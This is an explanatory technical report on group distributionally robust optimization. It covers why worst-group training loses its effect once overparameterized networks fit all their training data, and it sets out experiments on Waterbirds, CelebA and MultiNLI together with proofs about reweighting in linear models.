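# Why worst-group training fails in overparameterized neural networks

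## Groups, worst-group training and models that fit all their data

Ordinary training of a machine-learning model minimizes the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number, zero or above, that grows as a prediction gets worse. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead uses examples already sorted into groups and minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest average loss. Researchers use it because a model with good average accuracy can still perform much worse for some people than for others, and can rely on a pattern that holds in most of the data but fails in a small part of it.

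Large neural networks can fit every training example, including all those in the smallest group. Once they do, worst-group training has no loss left to reduce, and accuracy on new examples from the worst group is often close to that of ordinary training. Since 2019, researchers have studied why this happens, what prevents it, and whether it also happens in large language models.

### Birds, hair color and negation

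The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. According to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), the 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

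Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and uses only the background. It is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so the average hides the failure on that group.

Each combination of bird and background is a group. More generally, a group is a subset of the data fixed in advance, usually one combination of a label and a spurious attribute in this literature. A spurious attribute, such as the background here, is a property of the input that goes with the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, so the background classifier scores 95% on average and 0% on the worst group. Worst-group error is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

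Sagawa and colleagues used two more datasets, and most later work has kept all three. One of them, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces labeled by hair color, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. According to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men. A classifier that always predicted "dark" would be right on 85% of the photographs but wrong on every blond man.

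Each MultiNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses and often used a negation word when they wanted a contradiction. The spurious attribute is therefore whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Of the training pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions, against 30% of the pairs without one. Only about 7% of the pairs contain such a word, so a model gains much less on average from this shortcut than from the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

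| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond, dark hair | gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | negation word in the hypothesis | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

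This report uses the Waterbirds group names from Sagawa and colleagues, who made the images. The table in Idrissi and colleagues has the same four counts but appears to swap both the bird and background labels, so its smallest group is landbirds on water rather than waterbirds on land.

Waterbirds has so few training images of birds on the wrong background that a test set with the same proportions would measure accuracy on those small groups poorly. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. They compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The even validation set also helps in choosing training settings, and they warn that this choice would be harder for a practitioner whose validation data are as skewed as the training data.

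### Average loss and worst-group loss

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model and $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ for its loss on an input $x$ with label $y$. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples, its average training loss is

$$\hat L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,\in\,g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It minimizes the average over all examples, which is the same as an average over the groups weighted by their sizes:

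$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat L_g(\theta).$$

Group DRO, with $m$ groups, replaces the weighted average by a maximum:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\ \hat L_g(\theta).$$

Group DRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set of those that might occur after training. If the set is very broad, it includes distributions that will never occur, and the model becomes too pessimistic. Group DRO restricts the set to mixtures of the known groups, which differ only in the groups' proportions. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example of why these proportions might change. Its groups are patients who had different combinations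 of tests, and each group's share depends on which tests doctors happened to order when the data were collected.

A mixture gives each group a weight $q_g\ge 0$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the loss under that mixture is $\sum_g q_g \hat L_g(\theta)$. There are infinitely many mixtures, but the worst one always consists of a single group, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it:

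$$\sum_g q_g \hat L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \sum_g q_g \max_{h}\hat L_{h}(\theta)\ =\ \max_{h}\hat L_{h}(\theta).$$

Putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss turns the inequality into an equality. The possible weights form a simplex (a triangle for three groups, a tetrahedron for four), and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. A model that does well on its worst group therefore does at least as well on every mixture of the groups.

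Reweighting and subsampling are simpler ways to make small groups count for more. Reweighting, also called importance weighting, multiplies each example's loss by a weight, or samples examples with larger weights more often. The usual weight is the inverse of the group's share, $n/n_g$, which gives every group the same total weight. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. In Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that reweighting a subsampled dataset changes nothing, since its groups are already the same size.

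Reweighting fixes the weights before training, whereas group DRO adjusts them according to how well the model is doing. Whether this difference matters in principle depends on whether the loss is convex. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, which means that any local minimum is also a global one. For convex losses (and a bounded, convex set of models), Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting has the group DRO solution among its minimizers, but finding those weights is as hard as solving group DRO itself. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, suitable weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points and one parameter, group DRO finds a compromise with a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights lead to a solution that fits one point well and has a loss of 1.0 on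 the other.

### How the algorithm works

Computing every group's loss over the full training set to find the worst one before each step is far too slow on large datasets. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues instead keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group and needs only one example at a time. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka set it out in full in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (2022). Each group starts with weight $1/m$, and each step then goes as follows.

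1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly at random, then draw an example $(x,y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply the weight of that group by the exponential of its loss, $q_g \leftarrow q_g\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, and leave the other weights alone. The step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights react.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Update the model with a gradient step scaled by the new weight, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

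Suppose the four Waterbirds groups each have a weight of 0.25 and $\eta_q=0.1$, the value that Idrissi and colleagues used. If the algorithm draws a waterbird on land and the loss is 2, step 2 multiplies that group's weight by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$. After step 3, the group has a weight of about 0.289 and the other three have about 0.237 each. If the loss had been 0.1, the group's weight would have risen only to about 0.252. Over many steps, a group's weight is proportional to the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of the losses drawn from it so far, so groups with persistently high losses end up with most of the weight.

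Step 1 gives every group the same chance, so the gradient step in step 4 points, on average, in the direction that reduces the loss of the current mixture $q$. Steps 2 and 3 shift the mixture towards the groups with the highest loss. This can be seen as a game in which one player picks the model and the other picks the mixture. An earlier algorithm for group DRO chose the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They report that their gradual update adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. In practice, they draw small batches of examples and add momentum to the model's updates.

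For convex losses, the algorithm comes with a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group loss of the model, averaged over its first $T$ steps, and the lowest worst-group loss that any model in the family can reach. If the loss is at most $B_\ell$, its gradients have length at most $B_\nabla$ and the parameters have length at most $B_\Theta$, then the expected gap satisfies

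$$\mathbb{E}\,[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}.$$

The bound on the gap thus shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so four times as many steps halve it. The factor $m$ makes the bound weak when there are many groups. Soma and colleagues improved it by a factor of roughly $\sqrt m$ by drawing groups according to their current weights instead of uniformly, but they overlooked that the worst mixture depends on the model the algorithm returns. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) corrects their analysis and proves a rate of order $\sqrt{m\log m/T}$ with one example per step.

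No such guarantee covers neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Existing analyses of non-convex problems of this kind show only that training reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which may be far from the best solution. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026), Cao, Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for a single neuron, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through one fixed function. Even this result requires assumptions about the input distribution, and the neuron they obtain matches the best one only up to a constant factor.

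### When the model fits everything

A convergence guarantee would not settle how the model does on new data in any case. In practice the algorithm draws its examples from a finite training set, over and over, so what it reduces is training loss. The loss of a model on new examples from group $g$, written $L_g(\theta)$, splits into two parts:

$$L_g(\theta)=\hat L_g(\theta)+\delta_g,\qquad \delta_g:=L_g(\theta)-\hat L_g(\theta).$$

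The term $\delta_g$ is the group's generalization gap, the difference between its test loss and its training loss $\hat L_g$. It can be small for a group with thousands of examples and large for a group with 56. Group DRO acts directly only on $\hat L_g$.

A model is overparameterized if it has enough capacity to fit every training example, and it interpolates the data if it does fit them all, with zero training error. Modern neural networks commonly interpolate and still predict well on average. They can also fit a small group's training examples without learning anything that applies to new members of that group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes in its discussion of group DRO that a large network can rely mainly on spurious features and still be perfect or nearly perfect on the minority examples in its training set.

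Suppose a model has zero loss on every training example. Its average loss and its worst-group loss are then both zero. Because losses are never negative, the model is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. It is also optimal for reweighting, whatever the weights.

The usual classification loss approaches zero without ever reaching it, but the argument survives. The ERM average is a sum of non-negative terms $\frac{n_g}{n}\hat L_g$, so no single term can exceed the total, and therefore

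$$\max_g \hat L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{n}{\min_g n_g}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

For Waterbirds, the factor $n/\min_g n_g$ is 4,795/56, or about 86. If ordinary training brings the average training loss down to 0.0001, the training loss on the worst group is at most 0.0086. The worst-group loss must therefore approach zero as the average does.

Two networks trained on Waterbirds can both reach zero training loss, one by learning to recognize birds and the other by relying on the background and memorizing the 240 exceptions individually. On new pictures of waterbirds on land, the first would do well and the second would mostly fail. Running the group DRO algorithm on the second network would not repair it. With a loss of zero, step 2 multiplies each weight by $e^0=1$ and the gradient in step 4 is zero, so neither the weights nor the parameters change. Something other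 than the final value of the objective must therefore determine which network a training run produces.

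## Fine-tuning experiments with and without strong regularization

### How the effect of fixed weights fades

Researchers tested fixed weights before they tested group DRO. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019; preprint 2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving the two classes different weights in the loss. They used 5,000 training images of each animal from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The two classes were the same size, so the weights had no imbalance to correct and their effect was easy to measure. Putting more weight on dogs should make a network label more test images as dogs. Byrd and Lipton tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256. For each one, they trained nine networks from different random starting points for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

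Early in training, the share of test images labeled as dogs depended on the weights. This effect began to fade long after the networks had fitted all their training data, and after 1,000 epochs the share had no clear relation to the weights. The fading took longest under the most extreme weights. Networks with different weights also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the random starting points under a single weighting. These two figures are not quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine networks before comparing weightings, which removes much of the random variation.

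They found the same fading in BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so training would ordinarily stop while the weights still mattered.

Cats and dogs are distinct classes, so a perfect classifier would be the same under any weights. To check whether this explained the result, Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label. The network could still fit all the training images, and the weights still had little effect in the end.

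An L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 restored some of the importance weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not, although practitioners often use the two methods interchangeably. Byrd and Lipton explain that once a network has fitted its data, it can lower the usual classification loss further just by making its parameters larger. As the parameters grow, the examples nearest the decision boundary dominate the loss, and the boundary comes to depend on where those examples lie rather than on their weights. An L2 penalty limits this growth, but dropout does not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of why the weights' effect fades. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about using an L2 penalty as a remedy because the weights' effect then depends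 on the penalty's strength, which they saw no principled way to choose.

Residual networks, a common design for image recognition, were an exception, since the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network for each small batch of examples, but they could not explain why.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the main experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128, three random starting points and 500 epochs. By about epoch 230, the networks labeled half of the test images as dogs under every weighting. Again, L2 penalties restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Vo also compared two models on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. Logistic regression cannot separate the crescents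 because its boundary is a straight line, and the position of that line still depended on the weights at the end of training. A small neural network separated the crescents completely, and its final boundary did not depend on the weights.

The replication differed from the original conclusions in one respect. When Vo made one animal up to 16 times as common as the other in the training data, weighting did not correct the imbalance, with or without an L2 penalty. Vo suspects this was partly because the training sets varied in size. The penalty may also have been too weak. Its coefficient was again 0.001, and the penalties that later worked for group DRO were 100 to 1,000 times as large.

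Neither study explains why weights help early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but not the two rare ones until step 183. With reweighting, it made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights change the order in which a network learns these distinctions but not its final state.

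### Group DRO trained to convergence

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether group DRO, whose weights adapt during training, would do better. They fine-tuned ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. Both networks had already been trained on other data. Sagawa and colleagues first used standard settings and trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI, by which point the networks fitted almost all the training data. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, for ERM and used the same rate for group DRO. They then repeated the comparison with a much stronger L2 penalty, and again with very short training.

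The table gives their worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training data | Group DRO, training data | ERM, test data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| To convergence | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| To convergence | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
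| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

At convergence, ERM had average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, far above its accuracy on the worst groups. In slides about the work, Sagawa and colleagues give the Waterbirds test error for each group: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. The training error was zero in every group, so all of the test error came from a failure to generalize to new images.

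The paper's text describes the group DRO networks as performing similarly to the ERM networks. That is true on CelebA, where their worst-group accuracies are identical, and on MultiNLI, where they differ by 0.7 points, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 16.9 points better. The random choice of test images cannot explain a gap this large, since the paper elsewhere puts the standard deviation of such figures at about 2 points. That standard deviation leaves out variation between training runs, which might explain some of the gap.

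The gap between group DRO and ERM on Waterbirds is consistent with the argument about zero loss. The two algorithms can still reach different networks that fit all the data, because group DRO gives small groups more influence during training. Batch normalization may also matter, since ResNet50 uses it and Byrd and Lipton's weights kept some effect only in networks that had it. But the CelebA network had the same design and showed no difference between the algorithms. The Waterbirds result is best read as a partial failure, because group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM but still fell about 20 points short of its own average accuracy of 97.4%.

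Group DRO has even less loss to reduce when it starts from a classifier that has already been trained. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied group DRO to such classifiers. This improved average accuracy across groups on most datasets, but the starting losses were often so low that the parameters hardly changed.

### Strong L2 penalties

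With an L2 penalty, ERM and group DRO minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_g \hat L_g(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The usual regularization coefficient for ResNet50, $\lambda=0.0001$, is too small to keep the network from fitting all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. At these values, fitting every example would require parameters so large that the added penalty would exceed the reduction in training loss. Some training loss therefore remains, and minimizing the average loss produces a different network from minimizing the worst-group loss.

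Mistakes on a small group add little to the average training loss that ERM minimizes. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 100% to 35.7%. If the worst group was the 56 waterbirds on land, ERM got 36 of them wrong, which added only 0.75 percentage points to the average training error. On CelebA, getting about 830 of the 1,387 blond men wrong adds about 0.5 points. Memorizing these exceptions no longer improved the penalized training objective, and worst-group test accuracy also fell, from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 37.8% on CelebA.

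Group DRO cannot ignore a small group in this way, and it kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5% on Waterbirds and 93.4% on CelebA. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so the models kept most of this worst-group accuracy on new images. Worst-group test accuracy reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while average test accuracy stayed at 96.6% and 93.5%, respectively.

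On Waterbirds, group DRO also had higher *average* training accuracy than ERM (99.1% against 97.6%), which a trade-off between groups does not fully explain. One possible reason is that the worst group's loss is larger than the average loss, so reducing it justifies larger parameters under the same penalty. The penalty would then have restricted the group DRO network less than the ERM network.

Comparing the two methods within a row of the table can also exaggerate how much the penalty helped group DRO. On Waterbirds, the methods differ by 63.3 points under the strong penalty, but much of that gap comes from ERM's decline. Group DRO gained 7.7 points over its result at convergence. On CelebA it gained 45.6 points, so CelebA is the clearer example of a penalty making worst-group training work.

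When Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the penalty, they also had to cut the learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, because batch normalization interacts with L2 penalties and training became unstable otherwise. Their experiments therefore do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the lower learning rate. Later results suggest that the penalty's effect depends on the learning rate. *Rank2Replace* (2026), which uses group DRO as a baseline, reports that raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001 but lowered it from 58.3% to 49.3% at 0.001.

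The penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They give no explanation. This result may not hold for every worst-group method. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which describes a variant of group DRO for structured prediction, treats weight decay as part of what makes the method robust and recommends values of roughly 0.05 to 0.15. Later theory on how strong a penalty must be helps explain why a setting that works for one model may do nothing for another.

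### Early stopping

Early stopping worked on all three datasets. Sagawa and colleagues kept the standard settings but trained ResNet50 for only one epoch and BERT for three. Group DRO then reached a worst-group test accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Its average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of ERM stopped at the same point.

With batches of 128 images, one epoch on Waterbirds is about 38 parameter updates. After one epoch, the ERM network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% of a classifier that uses only the background. Training it to convergence raised worst-group accuracy to 60.0%, so ERM did better by fitting the exceptions than by leaving them unfitted, even though it generalized poorly from them. Longer training hurt group DRO, whose worst-group accuracy fell from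 86.0% after one epoch to 76.9% after 300.

In several of these short runs, test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. One likely cause is that training accuracy was averaged over the epoch, while the network was still improving quickly. This makes the training figures for early stopping less reliable than those for the L2 penalty.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, early stopping barely changed ERM's worst-group test accuracy (66.0%, against 65.7% at convergence) but raised group DRO's from 66.4% to 77.7%. The two early-stopped networks differed by 11.7 points in worst-group test accuracy but only 4.7 points in worst-group training accuracy, so better training accuracy on the worst group accounts for only part of group DRO's advantage. The group DRO network also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

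### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalized worse. On Waterbirds, the group DRO network's test accuracy was 15.4 points below its training accuracy for waterbirds on land, but only 1.0 point below for landbirds on land. Test accuracy for waterbirds on land was 84.6%, so the network must still have fitted all 56 training images in that group.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a rough estimate of each group's generalization gap to its training loss:

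$$\hat\theta_{\text{adj}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

The square root follows the form of standard generalization bounds, in which the gap shrinks as the number of examples grows. The user has to tune the constant $C$. With $C=2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation set, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Suppose the training loss is 0.05 for these waterbirds and 0.20 for the landbirds. Plain group DRO would prioritize the landbirds. The adjusted losses are 0.32 and 0.23, so the adjusted version still prioritizes the waterbirds.

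The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$, the adjustment was too strong, improving accuracy on the small groups but reducing it on landbirds on land. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%.

This method still works only while some training loss remains. The added terms do not depend on $\theta$, and training losses cannot be negative, so the adjusted objective cannot fall below $C/\sqrt{\min_g n_g}$. Every network that fits all the data reaches this minimum. The adjustment therefore changes which group counts as the worst while the network is still making errors, but it cannot rank networks that already fit all the data.

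### Comparison with fixed weights

Group DRO also has to outperform reweighting, the simpler method. To compare them, Sagawa and colleagues reweighted by drawing examples from every group equally often. They used worst-group validation accuracy to tune the L2 penalty for the two image datasets and to choose the stopping epoch for all three datasets. Only group DRO had the size adjustment, which they tried at a single penalty strength to limit the advantage of extra tuning. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations that reflect the size of the test set.

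| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting by sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, reweighting achieved most of the improvement over ERM. Group DRO's further advantage of 3.4 and 5.6 points is only about 1.5 to 2 times the standard deviation of such a difference, and part of it may come from the size adjustment. Later comparisons, with repeated runs and more methods, give more evidence on whether this advantage is real. The MultiNLI difference is much too large to be explained by chance in the test set. There, equal sampling appears to have driven the rare group's loss very low while doing worse on the other groups. Equal sampling does not adjust for some groups being harder to fit than others.

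Better weights might close this gap, but the earlier counterexample with two data points shows that there may be none to find. Give the points weights $w$ and $1-w$. The compromise that group DRO finds has a loss of 0.6 on both, so its weighted loss is 0.6 whatever $w$ is. Two lopsided solutions each have a loss of 1.0 on one point and, to keep the arithmetic simple, 0 on the other. Their weighted losses are $w$ and $1-w$, and

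$$\min(w,\,1-w)\ \le\ 0.5\ <\ 0.6 .$$

For any fixed weights, one of the two lopsided solutions therefore has a lower weighted loss than the compromise, so minimizing the weighted loss never leads to the compromise. This could not happen with convex losses, because the solution halfway between the lopsided ones would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, the average of 0 and 1.0.

The counterexample shows only what is possible, and the losses of BERT or ResNet50 may not have this shape. It also requires that no parameter value fits both points, because a model that fits every point is optimal under any weights. Group DRO can therefore have this advantage over fixed weights only while the network cannot fit all the training data, as with a strong penalty, or has not fit it yet.

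### Known groups, pretrained networks and tuning

ERM and group DRO shared the same data, network and training settings in each experiment, whether at convergence, with a strong penalty or with early stopping. The experiments can therefore show that the choice of objective makes a large difference in some training regimes and almost none in others. How this depends on the network remains untested, because each dataset was used with only one architecture of one size. Both networks were also pretrained, which probably matters a great deal for early stopping. A network with random parameters could hardly learn to recognize birds in 38 updates, so the 86.0% on Waterbirds must come largely from features that ResNet50 already had.

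The experiments also cover only three datasets, and in all of them the researchers knew the spurious attribute and used it to define the groups. To test the effect of imperfect knowledge, Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA with a strong penalty but replaced gender with a related label, whether the person wears lipstick. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Approximate groups can thus be enough, at least when one of the labels is close to the attribute that matters.

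Even with correct groups, worst-group training protects only against changes in the groups' proportions. The examples within a group can also change, for example if the waterbirds on land in the test set are different species from those in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests a moderate shift of this kind on Waterbirds and reports notable drops in worst-group accuracy for most existing methods.

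The tuned comparison relied on validation data with group labels, and on Waterbirds those data were also more balanced than the training set. Access to these data does not by itself explain the advantage of group DRO, since ERM had the same access. Tuning raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 63.7% on Waterbirds, from 41.1% to 47.8% on CelebA and from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. The published standard deviations leave out variation between training runs. Idrissi and colleagues later trained every setting five times to measure this variation, though they also chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy.

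## Proofs that weights stop mattering once the data are fitted

A model with zero loss on every training example is optimal for ERM, reweighting and group DRO, but the three methods could still reach different zero-loss models. Proving that the methods are equivalent requires showing that training reaches the same model regardless of the weights.

An algorithm's tendency to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the data is its implicit bias. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that under certain conditions the weights do not affect it. Their proofs cover a broad class of methods, which they name generalized reweighting. At step $t$, such a method gives example $i$ a weight $w_i^{(t)}$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss

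$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^{(t)}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

ERM gives every example the weight $1/n$. Reweighting with $m$ groups gives each example in group $g$ the fixed weight $1/(m\,n_g)$. Group DRO divides each group's current weight equally among its examples, so $w_i^{(t)}=q_g^{(t)}/n_g$. Earlier proofs had covered only fixed weights.

### Linear models with squared loss

The proof is simplest for a linear model, which predicts $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, the sum of the input's coordinates multiplied by the matching parameters. Let the loss be $\frac12(\langle\theta,x\rangle-y)^2$, and suppose that the model has more parameters than there are examples. Suppose also that the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others. Infinitely many choices of $\theta$ then fit every label. With learning rate $\eta$, a gradient step is

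$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i .$$

The factor in front of $x_i$ is a number, so each update is a linear combination of the training inputs. The weights change only the coefficients. Therefore, $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all their linear combinations, however long training lasts.

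Only one point within reach fits every label. Suppose there were two, and let $v$ be the difference between them. They make the same prediction on each training input, so $\langle v,x_i\rangle=0$ for every $i$. But $v$ also lies in the span, so $v=\sum_i c_i x_i$ for some numbers $c_i$, and

$$\langle v,v\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\langle v,x_i\rangle=0 .$$

The difference has length zero, so the two points are the same. Because the inputs are linearly independent, parameters in this set that nearly fit all the labels must lie near this point. So if the training loss goes to zero, training converges to this point. The point depends on the data and on where training started, but not on the weights.

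Take two examples, $x_1=(1,1,0)$ with label 1 and $x_2=(1,0,1)$ with label −1, and start from $\theta=(0,0,0)$. Every point that training can reach has the form $a(1,1,0)+b(1,0,1)=(a+b,\,a,\,b)$. Fitting the labels requires

$$2a+b=1,\qquad a+2b=-1,$$

which gives $a=1$, $b=-1$ and $\theta=(0,1,-1)$. Many other parameters fit both labels, such as $(1,0,-2)$, but gradient descent from zero cannot reach them. The table shows the parameters under three pairs of weights, with a learning rate of 0.5.

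| Weights on the two examples | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.00, 0.25, −0.25) | (0.00, 0.94, −0.94) | (0.00, 1.00, −1.00) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.40, 0.45, −0.05) | (0.22, 0.74, −0.52) | (0.00, 1.00, −1.00) |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | (−0.40, 0.05, −0.45) | (−0.22, 0.52, −0.74) | (0.00, 1.00, −1.00) |

The weights strongly affect the model at first. Its prediction on the new input $(1,0,0)$ is its first parameter, so after one step the models trained with the two unequal weightings predict 0.40 and −0.40. Each model soon nearly fits the example with the larger weight, and that example's error then contributes little to the gradient. The other example still has a large error, so it accounts for most of the later updates despite its small weight. All three parameters come within 0.01 of their final values after 17 steps with equal weights, and after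 62 steps with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

The starting point does affect the result. Training from $(1,0,0)$ ends at $(\frac13,\frac23,-\frac43)$, again under any positive weights. A pretrained model can therefore reach a different solution from a randomly initialized one, but reweighting its training examples does not change that solution.

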